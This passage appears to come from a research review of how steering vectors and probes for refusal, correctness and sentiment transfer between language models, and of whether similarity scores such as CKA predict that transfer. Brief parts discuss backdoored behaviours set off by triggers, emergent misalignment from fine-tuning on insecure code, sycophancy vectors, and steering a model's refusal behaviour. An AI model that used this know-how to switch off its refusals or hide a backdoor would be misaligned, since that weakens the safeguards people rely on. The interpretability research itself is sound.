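- The refusal direction is the difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions, which they used for steering.
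- The correctness direction is the average activation for a correct answer minus the average for incorrect ones, from 50 labelled questions. They used it to choose among candidate answers on ARC, a set of science questions, and TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.
- The sentiment probe is the difference of means between 50 positive and 50 negative film reviews.

Only the refusal direction tests an intervention. The other two tools read activations without changing them.

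The main comparison varied the prompts used to fit the map. The general set had 5,400 ordinary questions from nine domains. The task prompts resembled the inputs the tool works on: harmful and harmless instructions for refusal, questions with candidate answers for correctness, and reviews for sentiment. Fitting the map used no labels. The table gives recovery for refusal and correctness, and accuracy for the sentiment probe. The target's own sentiment probe averaged 89.5 percent accuracy.

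| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| General | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| General, plus similar task prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| General, plus task prompts | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| Task prompts only | 101% | 87% | 99% | 88.8% |
| Control: random source direction, general map | 0% | −149% | −3% | 47.5% |

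A negative recovery means choosing answers with the carried direction was less accurate than choosing them from the target model's own token probabilities. Gemma-2-2B, for example, answered 52 percent of ARC questions correctly from its probabilities and 65 percent with its own correctness direction. Guessing among four options would be 25 percent accurate, so its recovery would be (25 − 52) / (65 − 52), or −208 percent.

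For refusal, the 95 percent interval for recovery is 37 to 70 percent with the general map and 99 to 106 percent with task prompts added. Armstrong and colleagues computed these intervals by resampling models, because pairs that share a model are not independent. Resampling pairs would have made the intervals two to three times narrower. Recovery can slightly exceed 100 percent because the target's own vector may not be the best possible one.

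The choice of strength explains some of the gap between maps. Each recovery in the table is measured at the lowest tested strength at which the target's own vector made it refuse at least half of the harmless prompts. Comparing the areas under the curves of refusal against strength instead gives a recovery of 67 percent for the general map and 95 percent with task prompts, which is a smaller gap but still a large one.

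Linear CKA at mid depth averaged 0.84 across 136 pairs of 17 models, including the 11 in the transfer experiments, compared with 0.01 for shuffled pairings. Every row uses the same models, so a CKA score computed once for each pair could not have predicted any of the variation in recovery, which ranged from 2 to 102 percent. Even for a single pair of models, we can't say whether a vector transfers without specifying the map.

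In one example, Armstrong and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-70B to name three jobs in computer programming while steering it with a refusal vector from Qwen2.5-7B. The model listed the jobs as usual when they used the general map, but when they added task prompts to the map, it refused in the same words as it did with its own refusal vector.

Adding 16 harmful and 16 harmless instructions to the general set raised average recovery to 102 percent. Of the 500 runs with this map, 97 percent recovered at least 80 percent of the target's own effect, and the weakest recovered 44 percent. Correctness needed more data. Recovery on ARC rose to 43 percent with 10 questions and 88 percent with 200. Model size and family made no clear difference to refusal once the map included task prompts. Steering Llama-3.1-70B from Llama-3.2-1B gave a recovery of 101 percent.

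### What the carried vector adds

High recovery with task prompts is limited evidence of a shared mechanism. If the fitting prompts include harmful and harmless instructions, the map learns how the target represents the difference between them. The carried vector will then be close to the target's own difference of means whenever the source separates the two kinds of prompt, even if the source's refusals don't depend on that difference.

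Mistral-7B's own refusal vector made it refuse only 20 percent of harmless prompts. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the model as a target because it refused only 9 percent of harmful prompts without steering, but they kept it as a source. With the full set of task prompts, every run from every source recovered at least 67 percent. A vector that barely worked in its own model could therefore steer others, so the procedure includes a check on the source.

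They also built refusal vectors directly in the target models from the same 16 prompts per class. These recovered 97 percent, while carried vectors recovered 103 percent in the same comparison. They conclude that carrying a refusal vector saves no labelling but shows that the mechanism corresponds across models. The 54 percent from the general map is better evidence of that correspondence, because that map was fitted on ordinary questions.

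Carrying correctness and sentiment tools is more useful. Without labels, the best direction the researchers could get in the target was the largest principal component of its activations, with a sign they chose. On ARC, this gave a recovery of −14 percent, compared with 88 percent for the carried direction. A sentiment probe carried through a map with 10 unlabelled reviews added was 9 points more accurate than one built in the target from 10 labelled reviews.

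### Coverage

Armstrong and colleagues explain the differences between maps by how well the fitting prompts cover the tool's direction. Let X and Y be the centred activations of the source and target on the fitting prompts, and let δ be the source's difference of means. Ridge regression with penalty λ gives the map

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

and the carried vector is δW, before rescaling. The coverage score is the share of δ's length that remains after the ridge penalty has shrunk it:

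c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, where S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀX

The matrix S multiplies the part of δ along each principal component of X by s / (s + λ), where s is the sum of the fitting prompts' squared coordinates along that component. Suppose λ = 1 and δ = (1, 1), with s = 9 along one component and s = 1/9 along the other. Then δS = (0.9, 0.1) and c = 0.64. If the fitting prompts don't vary along a direction, the carried vector loses the part of δ along that direction.

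Their proposition assumes that the two models correspond linearly, up to noise, on both the fitting prompts and the prompts that define the tool:

y = xA + b + noise

The noise must average zero for every x. The argument then has three steps:

1. The constant b cancels in a difference of means, so the target's own vector is δA on average.
2. The carried vector is δSA on average.
3. The error is therefore δ(S − I)A, which comes entirely from the part of δ that the fitting prompts leave uncovered.

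If θ is the angle between these two average vectors, then

sin θ ≤ κ√(1 − c²), where κ = ‖A‖‖δ‖ / ‖δA‖

Here ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch any vector, so κ is at least 1. κ is large when A stretches δ much less than it stretches some other direction. In the example with c = 0.64, if A is the identity, κ = 1 and the bound allows an angle of up to 50 degrees. The actual angle between (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 1) is 39 degrees.

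For refusal, average coverage was 0.46 with the mathematics prompts, 0.88 with the general set and 0.995 with task prompts added. The bound on sin θ is 0.47κ at a coverage of 0.88 and 0.10κ at 0.995. A bound of 1 or more gives no information, because sin θ can't exceed 1.

The linearity assumption is plausible but not certain. At mid depth, a linear map explained 47 percent of the variance on new prompts from the same domains, and a nonlinear kernel map explained only about 5 points more. The proposition treats the variance that the linear map doesn't explain as noise. It also leaves out the target's readout, so it can show that a carried vector will resemble the target's own vector, but not that either vector will have any effect.

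Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation between coverage and recovery was 0.67 for refusal, 0.71 for ARC and 0.68 for TruthfulQA. For sentiment, the rank correlation between coverage and the probe's accuracy relative to the target's own was 0.45. For refusal, average recovery was 99 percent in runs with coverage of at least 0.95 and 4 percent in runs with coverage below 0.8. Coverage needs no labels from the target, so one can compute it before steering.

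The prompts must produce the kind of activation the tool works on, which prompts on the same topic may not do. The general set included 600 ARC questions, but recovery on ARC was only 16 percent. Those prompts contained only the questions, while the correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer.

Coverage also explains why maps can fail in new domains. Maps fitted on one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight. A negative R² means the map predicts worse than always guessing the average activation. A single map fitted on all nine domains did almost as well in each domain as the map fitted on that domain alone, but a map fitted on eight domains had an R² of −0.62 on the ninth.

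Earlier results fit this account. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) transferred steering vectors for refusing harmful prompts and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. They had fitted their maps on data from each task.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) found weaker transfer for vectors that steer a model's language. In one Bulgarian–English test, Gemma-2-2B's own vector succeeded 31 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for a vector transferred from Gemma-2-9B. Languages more common in a sample of web text transferred better. If the text used to fit the map had a similar mix of languages, poor coverage of the rarer ones could explain this.

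### Predicting which pairs will work

Coverage shows whether the fitting prompts are adequate, but not which model to use as the source. Under the general map, the rank correlation between coverage and refusal recovery across model pairs was −0.05, so the correlation of 0.67 reported above comes mostly from differences between maps.

The target model strongly affected recovery with the general map. Average recovery by target model ranged from 12 percent for Qwen2.5-7B to 81 percent for Gemma-2-2B, while average recovery by source model ranged from 28 to 69 percent. CKA cannot capture differences between the two directions of transfer because it gives the same score when we swap the models.

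In their appendix on geometry, Armstrong and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.67 between RSA, a close relative of CKA, and the R² of the fitted map. This is evidence that models with similar geometry are easier to map. However, R² does not measure steering, and they did not test whether CKA predicts recovery across pairs.

Researchers have tested a measure called map KL, which includes the target's readout. They replaced the target's last-token activation with one mapped from the source, then used KL divergence to measure how much the target's next-token probabilities changed. A small change means that the target's later layers can use the mapped activation in place of the original.

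Across all pairs, the rank correlation between map KL and refusal recovery was −0.35, and its interval included zero. Among sources for the same target, the correlation was stronger, at −0.46. Choosing the source with the lowest map KL for each target raised average recovery from 54 to 67 percent, while choosing the best source in hindsight would have given 80 percent. Map KL is therefore useful for choosing a source when suitable task prompts are unavailable, though adding such prompts helps much more.

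### Controls that change the verdict

In the refusal experiments, random controls recovered at most 1 percent of the target's own effect. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, obtained a very different result after fine-tuning four small models on insecure code, which made them insert code into answers to unrelated questions. Syed computed a vector from how fine-tuning changed each model's activations, then subtracted it during generation.

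A model's own vector reduced the number of answers with unwanted code by 21 to 51 out of 115. Vectors carried over from another model reduced it by 13 to 46 in six of 12 tests. In all six, at least one control vector produced half of the reduction or more, so the reductions are weaker evidence of transfer than their size suggests. In tests of the models' own vectors, random and orthogonal controls had almost no effect in three of the four models.

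Syed suggests that the targets were sensitive to disturbance in general. Vector length may be part of the reason, since each control was as long as the vector under test. If the mapped vectors were much longer than the target's own vectors, any vector that long might disrupt the output. Syed also fitted the maps on only 115 prompts, which may have given poor coverage.

Controls are especially important when success means that a behaviour becomes less common. Random damage can easily stop a model from inserting code, but it is less likely to make the model politely refuse a harmless request. Syed notes that a 2026 study transferred a sycophancy vector between Llama and Qwen models without random or orthogonal controls. The study used a crosscoder, which describes both models' activations with a shared set of features. The result is encouraging, but it doesn't rule out that a general disturbance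 to the model caused the effect.

Patching needs another kind of control because the patched vector is supposed to carry information about a particular input. *Auditing Current-Vector Selectivity in Cross-Model Residual Transfer* replaces each transferred vector with one of the same norm from a different story that has the same answer label. If both vectors work equally well, the intervention may only be making that answer more likely, without transferring anything specific to the story.

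A group of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models answered 85.9 percent of questions about moral choices correctly without any intervention, 93.5 percent with the vector from the current story, and 84.9 percent with the vector from another story. In a group of Qwen-based models, a general answer direction had a strong effect, but replacing the current story's vector with another story's made no detectable difference. The result also depended on the task, since on a story-completion test the current story's vector made the Qwen-based group slightly more confident in the correct ending but no more accurate.

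The researchers used the correct answers to choose the sign of every vector, so these figures measure only whether the vector's specific content matters, not the accuracy gains one could obtain in practice.

### Stitching and its limits

In the version of stitching that Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak popularised in 2021, researchers freeze both networks and train only a map from one's early layers to the other's late layers, using the correct labels. If the stitched network is at least as accurate as the one that supplied the late layers, they count the two as compatible at that layer. Bansal and colleagues argued that networks with very different internal representations would fail this test.

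Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that networks trained on different tasks can pass this test. They trained one network to classify plain patches of colour and another to classify greyscale handwritten digits, then trained a map between them on the colour patches. The combined network classified the patches with 100 percent accuracy, although they contained no digits. The digit network's accuracy on its own task was 99.0 percent.

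Smith and colleagues replaced the early layers with random noise that formed ten clusters, one per class, and the stitch still succeeded. As long as the classes are separate, the stitching map can learn to send each cluster to a region that the late layers label correctly. Success therefore does not show that the two networks use the same information. Insulla and colleagues suggest also stitching from a network with random weights, to measure how much of the result comes from training the map.

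Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a stricter test:

1. For each training image, start from random noise and adjust it until the first network's early layers represent it almost exactly as they represent the image.
2. Run the second network on the adjusted noise and record its outputs or activations.
3. Train the map on the adjusted noise to reproduce what the second network did.
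4. Test the combined network on real images.

If the two networks rely on the same cues, the second should respond to the adjusted noise much as it would to the original image. The learned map then also works on real images. If they rely on different cues, the second network's response to the noise poorly predicts its response to the original image, and the combined network fails.

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried this with a network that had learned to classify images by a coloured pixel planted in each one. In ordinary stitching, its deep layers scored as highly compatible with those of a normal image classifier, but under the stricter test, agreement with the normal classifier quickly fell to chance. The test works only if the map's training target comes from the second network, because the noise has the same correct labels as the original images. The evidence is limited to image classifiers,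 and the researchers acknowledge that there is no definitive measure of functional similarity to check the results against.

*Model Alignment Search* (2025) tests specific interventions between networks. It trains an invertible linear transformation for each network to isolate a shared subspace, then copies the values in that subspace from one network to the other. For instance, if the subspace holds the number of items in a counting task, the receiving network should continue as if it had counted that number itself. Training requires specifying what the receiving network should do after each copy, which is easy for counting but much harder for a property such as truthfulness.

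## What studies found when they measured both

Few studies report both a similarity score and the effect of an intervention, and most of those change activations within one model instead of transferring a vector from one model to another. The studies also use different measures, including cosine similarity and how well probes transfer between models, and a result for one measure may not hold for another.

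### CKA on problems that models fail and solve

Usama and Chang used 800 problems covering mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. They sorted the problems by how many of 14 models solved them and averaged linear CKA over the 91 pairs of models.

CKA was 0.897 on the 201 problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on the 224 that at least ten solved. If similar geometry came from a shared way of solving problems, CKA should be higher on the problems that most models solve. The gap between the two groups was about the same when Usama and Chang added two models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. The gap was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and almost zero for everyday situations. It reversed for mathematics, where CKA was 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that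 succeed must work in similar ways, but they thought of this explanation after seeing the result.

The main weakness is that ordinary CKA is biased upward when there are few samples relative to units. With about 200 problems and layers of 2,000 to 4,000 units, it would give unrelated noise a score of 0.91 to 0.95. Real activations have a lower baseline, but if hard problems spread activations over more directions, the bias alone would raise CKA on those problems. Nearest-neighbour overlap doesn't have this bias, and it was also higher on hard problems, at 0.645 against 0.584. That makes the CKA gap more credible, although the paper reports the same two values for five neighbours and for ten, so one of the labels must be wrong.

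Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where a probe for correctness first beat chance. CKA was 0.875 before this "decision" and 0.274 after it, and the drop exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. But the split depends on a weak probe, and the paper elsewhere reports a CKA of 0.917 for deep layers. A drop confined to the last few layers might reconcile the two figures, but the size of the drop clearly depends on the layers compared.

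The correctness probe had barely beaten the baseline when applied to other models. Their intervention tested whether models use the information the probe detects by removing the probe's subspace from each model's own activations. This changed 1.5 percent of answers in a first run, which used only the five problems that all 14 models had solved. In a larger run, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models, it changed 3 to 7 percent of answers, averaging 5.5 percent.

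These ablations were done within each model, so they test whether that model causally uses the information, not whether interventions transfer between models. Only the probe was transferred. The ablations may also understate how much a model uses the information, because removing the direction a probe uses doesn't necessarily remove the difference between the classes.

### Directions for reading and directions for steering

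Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions that runs from a good probe to the plain difference of means:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference of class means, Σ is the covariance of activations within the classes, and λ sets how much the direction w takes that covariance into account. Suppose δ = (1, 1) and the variances within each class are 9 and 1. With λ = 0, w is proportional to (1/9, 1), because the first coordinate is too noisy to help much in telling the classes apart. As λ grows, w approaches (1, 1). Removing the λ = 0 direction from the activations would still leave 62 percent of the length of δ, so a model that used the class difference could still use much of it.

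In three language models, the best probes had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best probe direction had 21 to 64 percent of the steering effect of the difference of means at equal side effects. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference of means.

They also transferred both kinds of direction, probes and differences of means, between the models, using maps computed from 12,800 neutral texts. They did this for all six ordered pairs of models and both concepts. A transferred probe kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. A transferred difference of means kept 44 to 93 percent of the steering effect of the target model's own difference of means, and in 11 of the 12 cases it kept a smaller share than the probe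 did.

This suggests that models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is not decisive. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The target probes were also close to perfect, which compresses differences in the area under the curve. On a scale without this ceiling, carried probes kept 65 to 79 percent and did better than the steering vectors in nine cases. The maps explained 48 to 70 percent of the variance on neutral text but only 13 to 47 percent on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Poor coverage, which Armstrong and colleagues found to be very important, could therefore explain some of the lost steering effect.

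In the study, a probe and a steering vector for the same concept often kept different shares of their effect between the same two layers. CKA, which the study didn't measure, gives one score for a pair of layers on a given set of inputs, so it can't predict both shares.

*The Score Is Not the Structure* (Rahbar, 2026) found a similar difference between languages within one multilingual model, XGLM-1.7B. For each of 17 languages, Rahbar trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect subject–verb agreement, then tested it on the other 16. Probes transferred less well between languages with more dissimilar grammar, with a correlation of −0.66 between grammatical distance and accuracy. Weak probes may explain part of this trend, because four did no better than chance in their own language, and those four languages were among the five most distant. Without those four languages, the correlation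 was −0.47.

Steering worked across languages. Adding one language's direction while the model processed text in another raised the model's preference for the grammatical sentence by 2.85 nats more than a random direction did (a nat is a unit of log-probability). A language's own direction raised it by 6.21. After subtracting the effect of random directions, Rahbar found a correlation of −0.22 between distance and the steering effect. Treating the 272 ordered pairs as independent gave a p-value of 0.0006, but the pairs involve only 17 languages, and shuffling whole languages gave 0.155. The test may have missed a weak trend, but it doesn't support using distance, or how well a probe carries over to another language, to predict how well steering will work.

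### Injecting mapped activations

Cárdenas Piepereit mapped a model's whole activation for a prompt, rather than a single direction, and inserted it into another model. Three pairs were Qwen2-0.5B to Phi-3-mini, Qwen2-0.5B to Mistral-7B, and Phi-3-mini to Mistral-7B. For these, the maps were small neural networks applied at middle depth, and they retrieved the right match 45 to 50 percent of the time. CKA between these models was 0.16 to 0.42. In a fourth pair, Qwen2-0.5B and the encoder of FLAN-T5, CKA was below 0.02 and retrieval was at chance. Low CKA coincided with a failed map in this small set, although outliers probably distorted the score.

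To test the effect of a mapped activation, Cárdenas Piepereit gave the target model only the prompt "Answer:" and replaced the activation of its last token at a middle layer. The model then wrote 25 tokens, and the trial succeeded if the representation of this new text was closer to the source question than to any of the 19 others. With ten questions and three runs of each, 7 of 30 trials succeeded in Phi-3-mini, and none did when the mapped activation came from a wrong question. No trials succeeded in either pair with Mistral-7B as the target.

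The corrected p-value for Phi-3-mini was 0.047, but the test treats the three runs of each question as independent. If the seven successes came from only three questions, the fewest possible, a test that counted questions instead of runs would give an uncorrected p-value of 0.25 instead of 0.016. The successes were also loose matches. For example, after an injection for the square of 9, the model wrote about the area of a triangle.

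The failures in Mistral-7B are hard to interpret because the experiment never injected Mistral's own activation for a question. If injecting that activation had no effect either, the problem would be the injection method rather than the map. Three pairs are also too few to test whether CKA predicts success.

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, report the clearest case of an intervention failing despite closely matched activations. They fitted a linear map from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M and tested whether the smaller model's activations could help the larger one answer multi-step reasoning questions. After normalisation, the mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own. Adding them to the larger model at low strength had no detectable effect on its answers, and replacing its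 activations with them consistently made the answers worse. Rescaling the mapped vectors to the usual length didn't help.

A cosine of 0.97 can come from a component that all activations share. If the larger model's activations had an average cosine of 0.94 with one another, a map that returned their mean for every prompt would score √0.94 ≈ 0.97. Scaling each activation to length 1 would not remove the shared component, but subtracting the mean would. It's also possible that the smaller model had no useful intermediate result to transfer. The study shows that a high cosine is not enough for useful transfer in this setting, but not which step failed.

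### Geometry and effect within one model

*How Far Can You Steer?* found that, even within a single model, the cosine between two behaviours' steering vectors only weakly predicted the direction of one vector's effect on the other behaviour and hardly predicted its size. The study covered seven behaviours, including flattery and refusal, at seven depths. The rank correlation between the cosine and the signed effect ranged from 0.214 to 0.372 in individual models.

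A permutation test suggests that the signed result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effects on other behaviours were small, averaging 0.036 in probability at the most sensitive depth and 0.006 to 0.016 elsewhere. In a separate test with tuned layers and strengths, the vectors changed their own behaviours by 0.124. Measurement noise would weaken any correlation with effects as small as those on other behaviours. Pooling the depths would also weaken the correlation with the size of the effect, because that size varied so much with depth.

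Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task such as naming a country's capital. To build one, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. The study tested whether a vector from one wording of a task worked with another, using eight wordings of each of 12 tasks in six models, for a total of 4,032 ordered pairs. The task alone explained 40 to 59 percent of the variance in accuracy, and adding the cosine between the two wordings' vectors explained at most 1.1 percentage points more.

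Nadaf also counted cases where the cosine was above 0.80 but accuracy was below 40 percent. These made up 35 to 78 percent of cases, depending on the model, but many of them are not failures of transfer. In Llama-3.1-8B, vectors for finding synonyms were 35.7 percent accurate with their own wording and 31.6 percent accurate with other wordings. A pair with those figures would count as a failure even though the vector kept 89 percent of its accuracy. A vector's accuracy with its own wording predicted its accuracy with other wordings much better than the cosine did, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93.

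The study also compared steering with the logit lens, which applies a model's output weights directly to an earlier layer's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding function vectors produced the right capital 88 percent of the time, but the logit lens ranked it among the top ten tokens for at most 5.6 percent of countries at any layer. A nonlinear probe later raised that to 39.6 percent. The later layers evidently turn the added vector into an answer through steps that a linear reading of the activations doesn't capture.

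The best layer for reading a property may not be the best one for changing it. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) found this for numbers. In all six models, the activations for numbers on opposite sides of 10 were further apart than the difference in size would explain. This separation was clearest in the middle and later layers. Cacioli then pushed activations in one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. A push at layer 5 changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.621, compared with 0.018 at layer 16 and 0.058 at layer 23, near where the separation was strongest.

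Part of this 35-fold drop may come from the strength of the push. Cacioli set the strength by the size of the probe's weights at each layer rather than by the typical length of an activation, and the effect of random directions also fell, from 0.009 to 0.002. The effect was 70 times that of random directions at layer 5, 11 times at layer 16 and 34 times at layer 23. By this measure the effect is still larger in the early layers, but the gap is much smaller than in the raw figures.

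### A case where CKA predicts transfer

Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, found a very close relationship in small image classifiers between CKA and transfer, the passing of an ability from one network to another through training. The teacher network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. It learns to classify handwritten digits from MNIST using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same random weights as the teacher and trains only on images of random noise, learning to match the teacher's three spare outputs. It then classifies 54 percent of test digits correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

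Chauhan and Shah then pulled the two starting points apart:

θ_teacher = θ_student + λδ

Here θ is all of a network's starting weights, δ is a fixed random change, and λ took 16 values from 0 to 1.5. As λ grew, CKA between the networks' second hidden layers fell from 0.96, and the student's accuracy fell with it (correlation 0.98). The midpoint of the decline was near a CKA of 0.85, and the student was at chance below about 0.70. The teacher stayed more than 90 percent accurate throughout, so a bad teacher didn't cause the student's drop in accuracy.

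This is strong evidence that CKA can track transfer. The relationship was smooth, the researchers repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and they computed CKA on 10,000 images, so sample-size bias should be small. Other experiments support the idea that the student must align its hidden layers with the teacher's. Freezing the student's first layer of weights reduced its accuracy from 42 to 15 percent, while freezing the output weights reduced it only to 38 percent. Averaging the spare outputs of five teachers with different starting weights reduced accuracy from 64 to 20 percent, although the averaged outputs contained about as much information about the digits as one teacher's did.

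A second sweep in the same kind of network gave a different relationship between CKA and accuracy. Chauhan and Shah kept the shared starting weights and raised the teacher's learning rate. The student's accuracy fell from 57 percent to chance, while CKA fell only from 0.96 to 0.89. In the first sweep, a student with a CKA of 0.89 would have kept more than half of its advantage over guessing. A CKA threshold taken from the first sweep would therefore have failed in the second.

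The output weights help explain the difference. When Chauhan and Shah replaced them with new random ones, the two networks no longer shared a readout, and the student's accuracy fell from 64 percent to chance. CKA between the hidden layers, measured before the student was trained, doesn't depend on the output weights, so it couldn't have predicted this failure.

One can also train a model to have a higher CKA and see whether its behaviour changes. In a second study, Rahbar fine-tuned Pythia models on 627 sentences with an extra objective that rewarded CKA with brain scans of people reading the same sentences. CKA rose from 0.10 to 0.34, but the models got no better at a test of English grammar. Scans assigned to the wrong sentences still produced a CKA of up to 0.31, so most of the increase did not depend on how the brain responds to particular sentences. The small training batches probably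 contributed, because with only 16 sentences in each, a model can raise CKA just by making its representation of every sentence unlike the others. The lack of improvement in grammar is therefore weak evidence about what real similarity to the brain would do.

### Why a score can predict along one axis only

In the first sweep, a single number, λ, changed the teacher's hidden weights and output weights together. CKA measures only the hidden layer, but because everything else changed in step with that layer, CKA also indicated how much the readouts differed. Any two quantities that fall steadily as λ grows will be highly correlated across the 16 settings.

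Suppose the effect of an intervention carried between two representations is G + R, where G is the part that follows their similarity score and R is the part due to everything else, such as the readout, the map and the steering strength. If one setting changes G and R in proportion, the correlation between the score and the effect is 1. If R varies independently of G and has three times its standard deviation, the correlation is 1/√(1 + 9) = 0.32. If the pairs of representations also have similar scores, so that G's standard deviation is halved and R's is unchanged, the correlation falls to 1/√(1 + 36) = 0.16.

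Unrelated language models are closer to the independent case because they differ in architecture, training data and fine-tuning, each of which can change the readout without a matching change in CKA. Versions of one model, such as successive checkpoints, are closer to the controlled case. CKA may be a useful warning sign for them once someone has measured how an intervention's effect changes with the score. This is an extrapolation from small digit classifiers, and the learning-rate sweep shows that the measurement would have to cover the same kind of change as the one between the versions being compared.

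*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) builds the readout into the geometry by giving each concept a vector based on how a model's output responds to small changes in its activations. If v_s and v_t are the vectors for concepts s and t, a small step of fixed length along v_s changes the output for t in proportion to v_s·v_t/‖v_s‖. The Gram matrix of these vectors therefore predicts the side effects of steering, which a Gram matrix of ordinary activations can't do.

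The paper argues that language and vision models agree approximately up to a rotation in this space. To test this, it fits a rotation on some concepts and uses it to transfer steering vectors for other concepts to the target model. The comparisons include the target model's own vectors, random directions, a rotation fitted on mismatched concepts, and maps fitted on ordinary activations. The comparison with activation maps is especially useful because it tests whether including the readout improves on matching activations alone.

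The table gives the main results for each study. Asterisks mark the rows that involve transferring an activation or a direction from one model to another.

| Study and measure | Intervention | Pairs | Result | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usama and Chang: linear CKA | Removing a correctness probe's subspace within each model | 91 pairs for CKA; 8 models in the larger ablation | CKA 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones; 1.5–5.5% of answers change | Whether a model uses the information, not whether an intervention transfers |
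| Cárdenas Piepereit: CKA and retrieval* | Injecting mapped activations | 3 | Retrieval of 45–50% in all three; injection works in one, 23.3% against 0% | Good retrieval doesn't guarantee an effect; too few pairs to test CKA as a predictor |
| Zhang and Xin: cosine between mapped and real activations* | Adding or substituting mapped activations | 1 | Cosine of 0.97, no improvement in answers | A high cosine is not enough in this setting |
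| Sadeghi and Becker: success of carried probes* | Steering with a carried difference of means | 6 ordered pairs, 2 concepts | Probes keep 81–91%, steering vectors 44–93% | Reading and steering can transfer to different degrees |
| Rahbar: distance between languages | Steering one language with another's direction | 272, from 17 languages in one model | Probe transfer falls with distance (−0.66); no clear trend for steering | Transfer between languages, not between models |
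| Rahbar: linear CKA with brain scans | Training to raise CKA | Pythia models and one set of scans | CKA rises from 0.10 to 0.34, no gain in grammar | Training can raise the score without the intended correspondence |
| *How Far Can You Steer?*: cosine between steering vectors | Steering one behaviour and measuring another | 42 ordered pairs of behaviours, at 7 depths in 4 models | Rank correlation of 0.290 with signs, 0.042 without | Angles weakly predict the direction of an effect within a model |
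| Nadaf: cosine between function vectors | Using a vector with a different wording | 4,032 | Cosine adds at most 1.1 points of explained variance | The task matters far more than the angle, within a model |
| Cacioli: distances between numbers | Pushing along a category direction | 1 model, 5 layers | Effect of 0.621 at layer 5 and 0.018 at layer 16 | The clearest geometry need not be at the best layer for intervening |
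| Chauhan and Shah: linear CKA | Training a student on a teacher's spare outputs | 16 settings, 5 seeds | Correlation of 0.98 with student accuracy | CKA can track transfer closely along one controlled axis |
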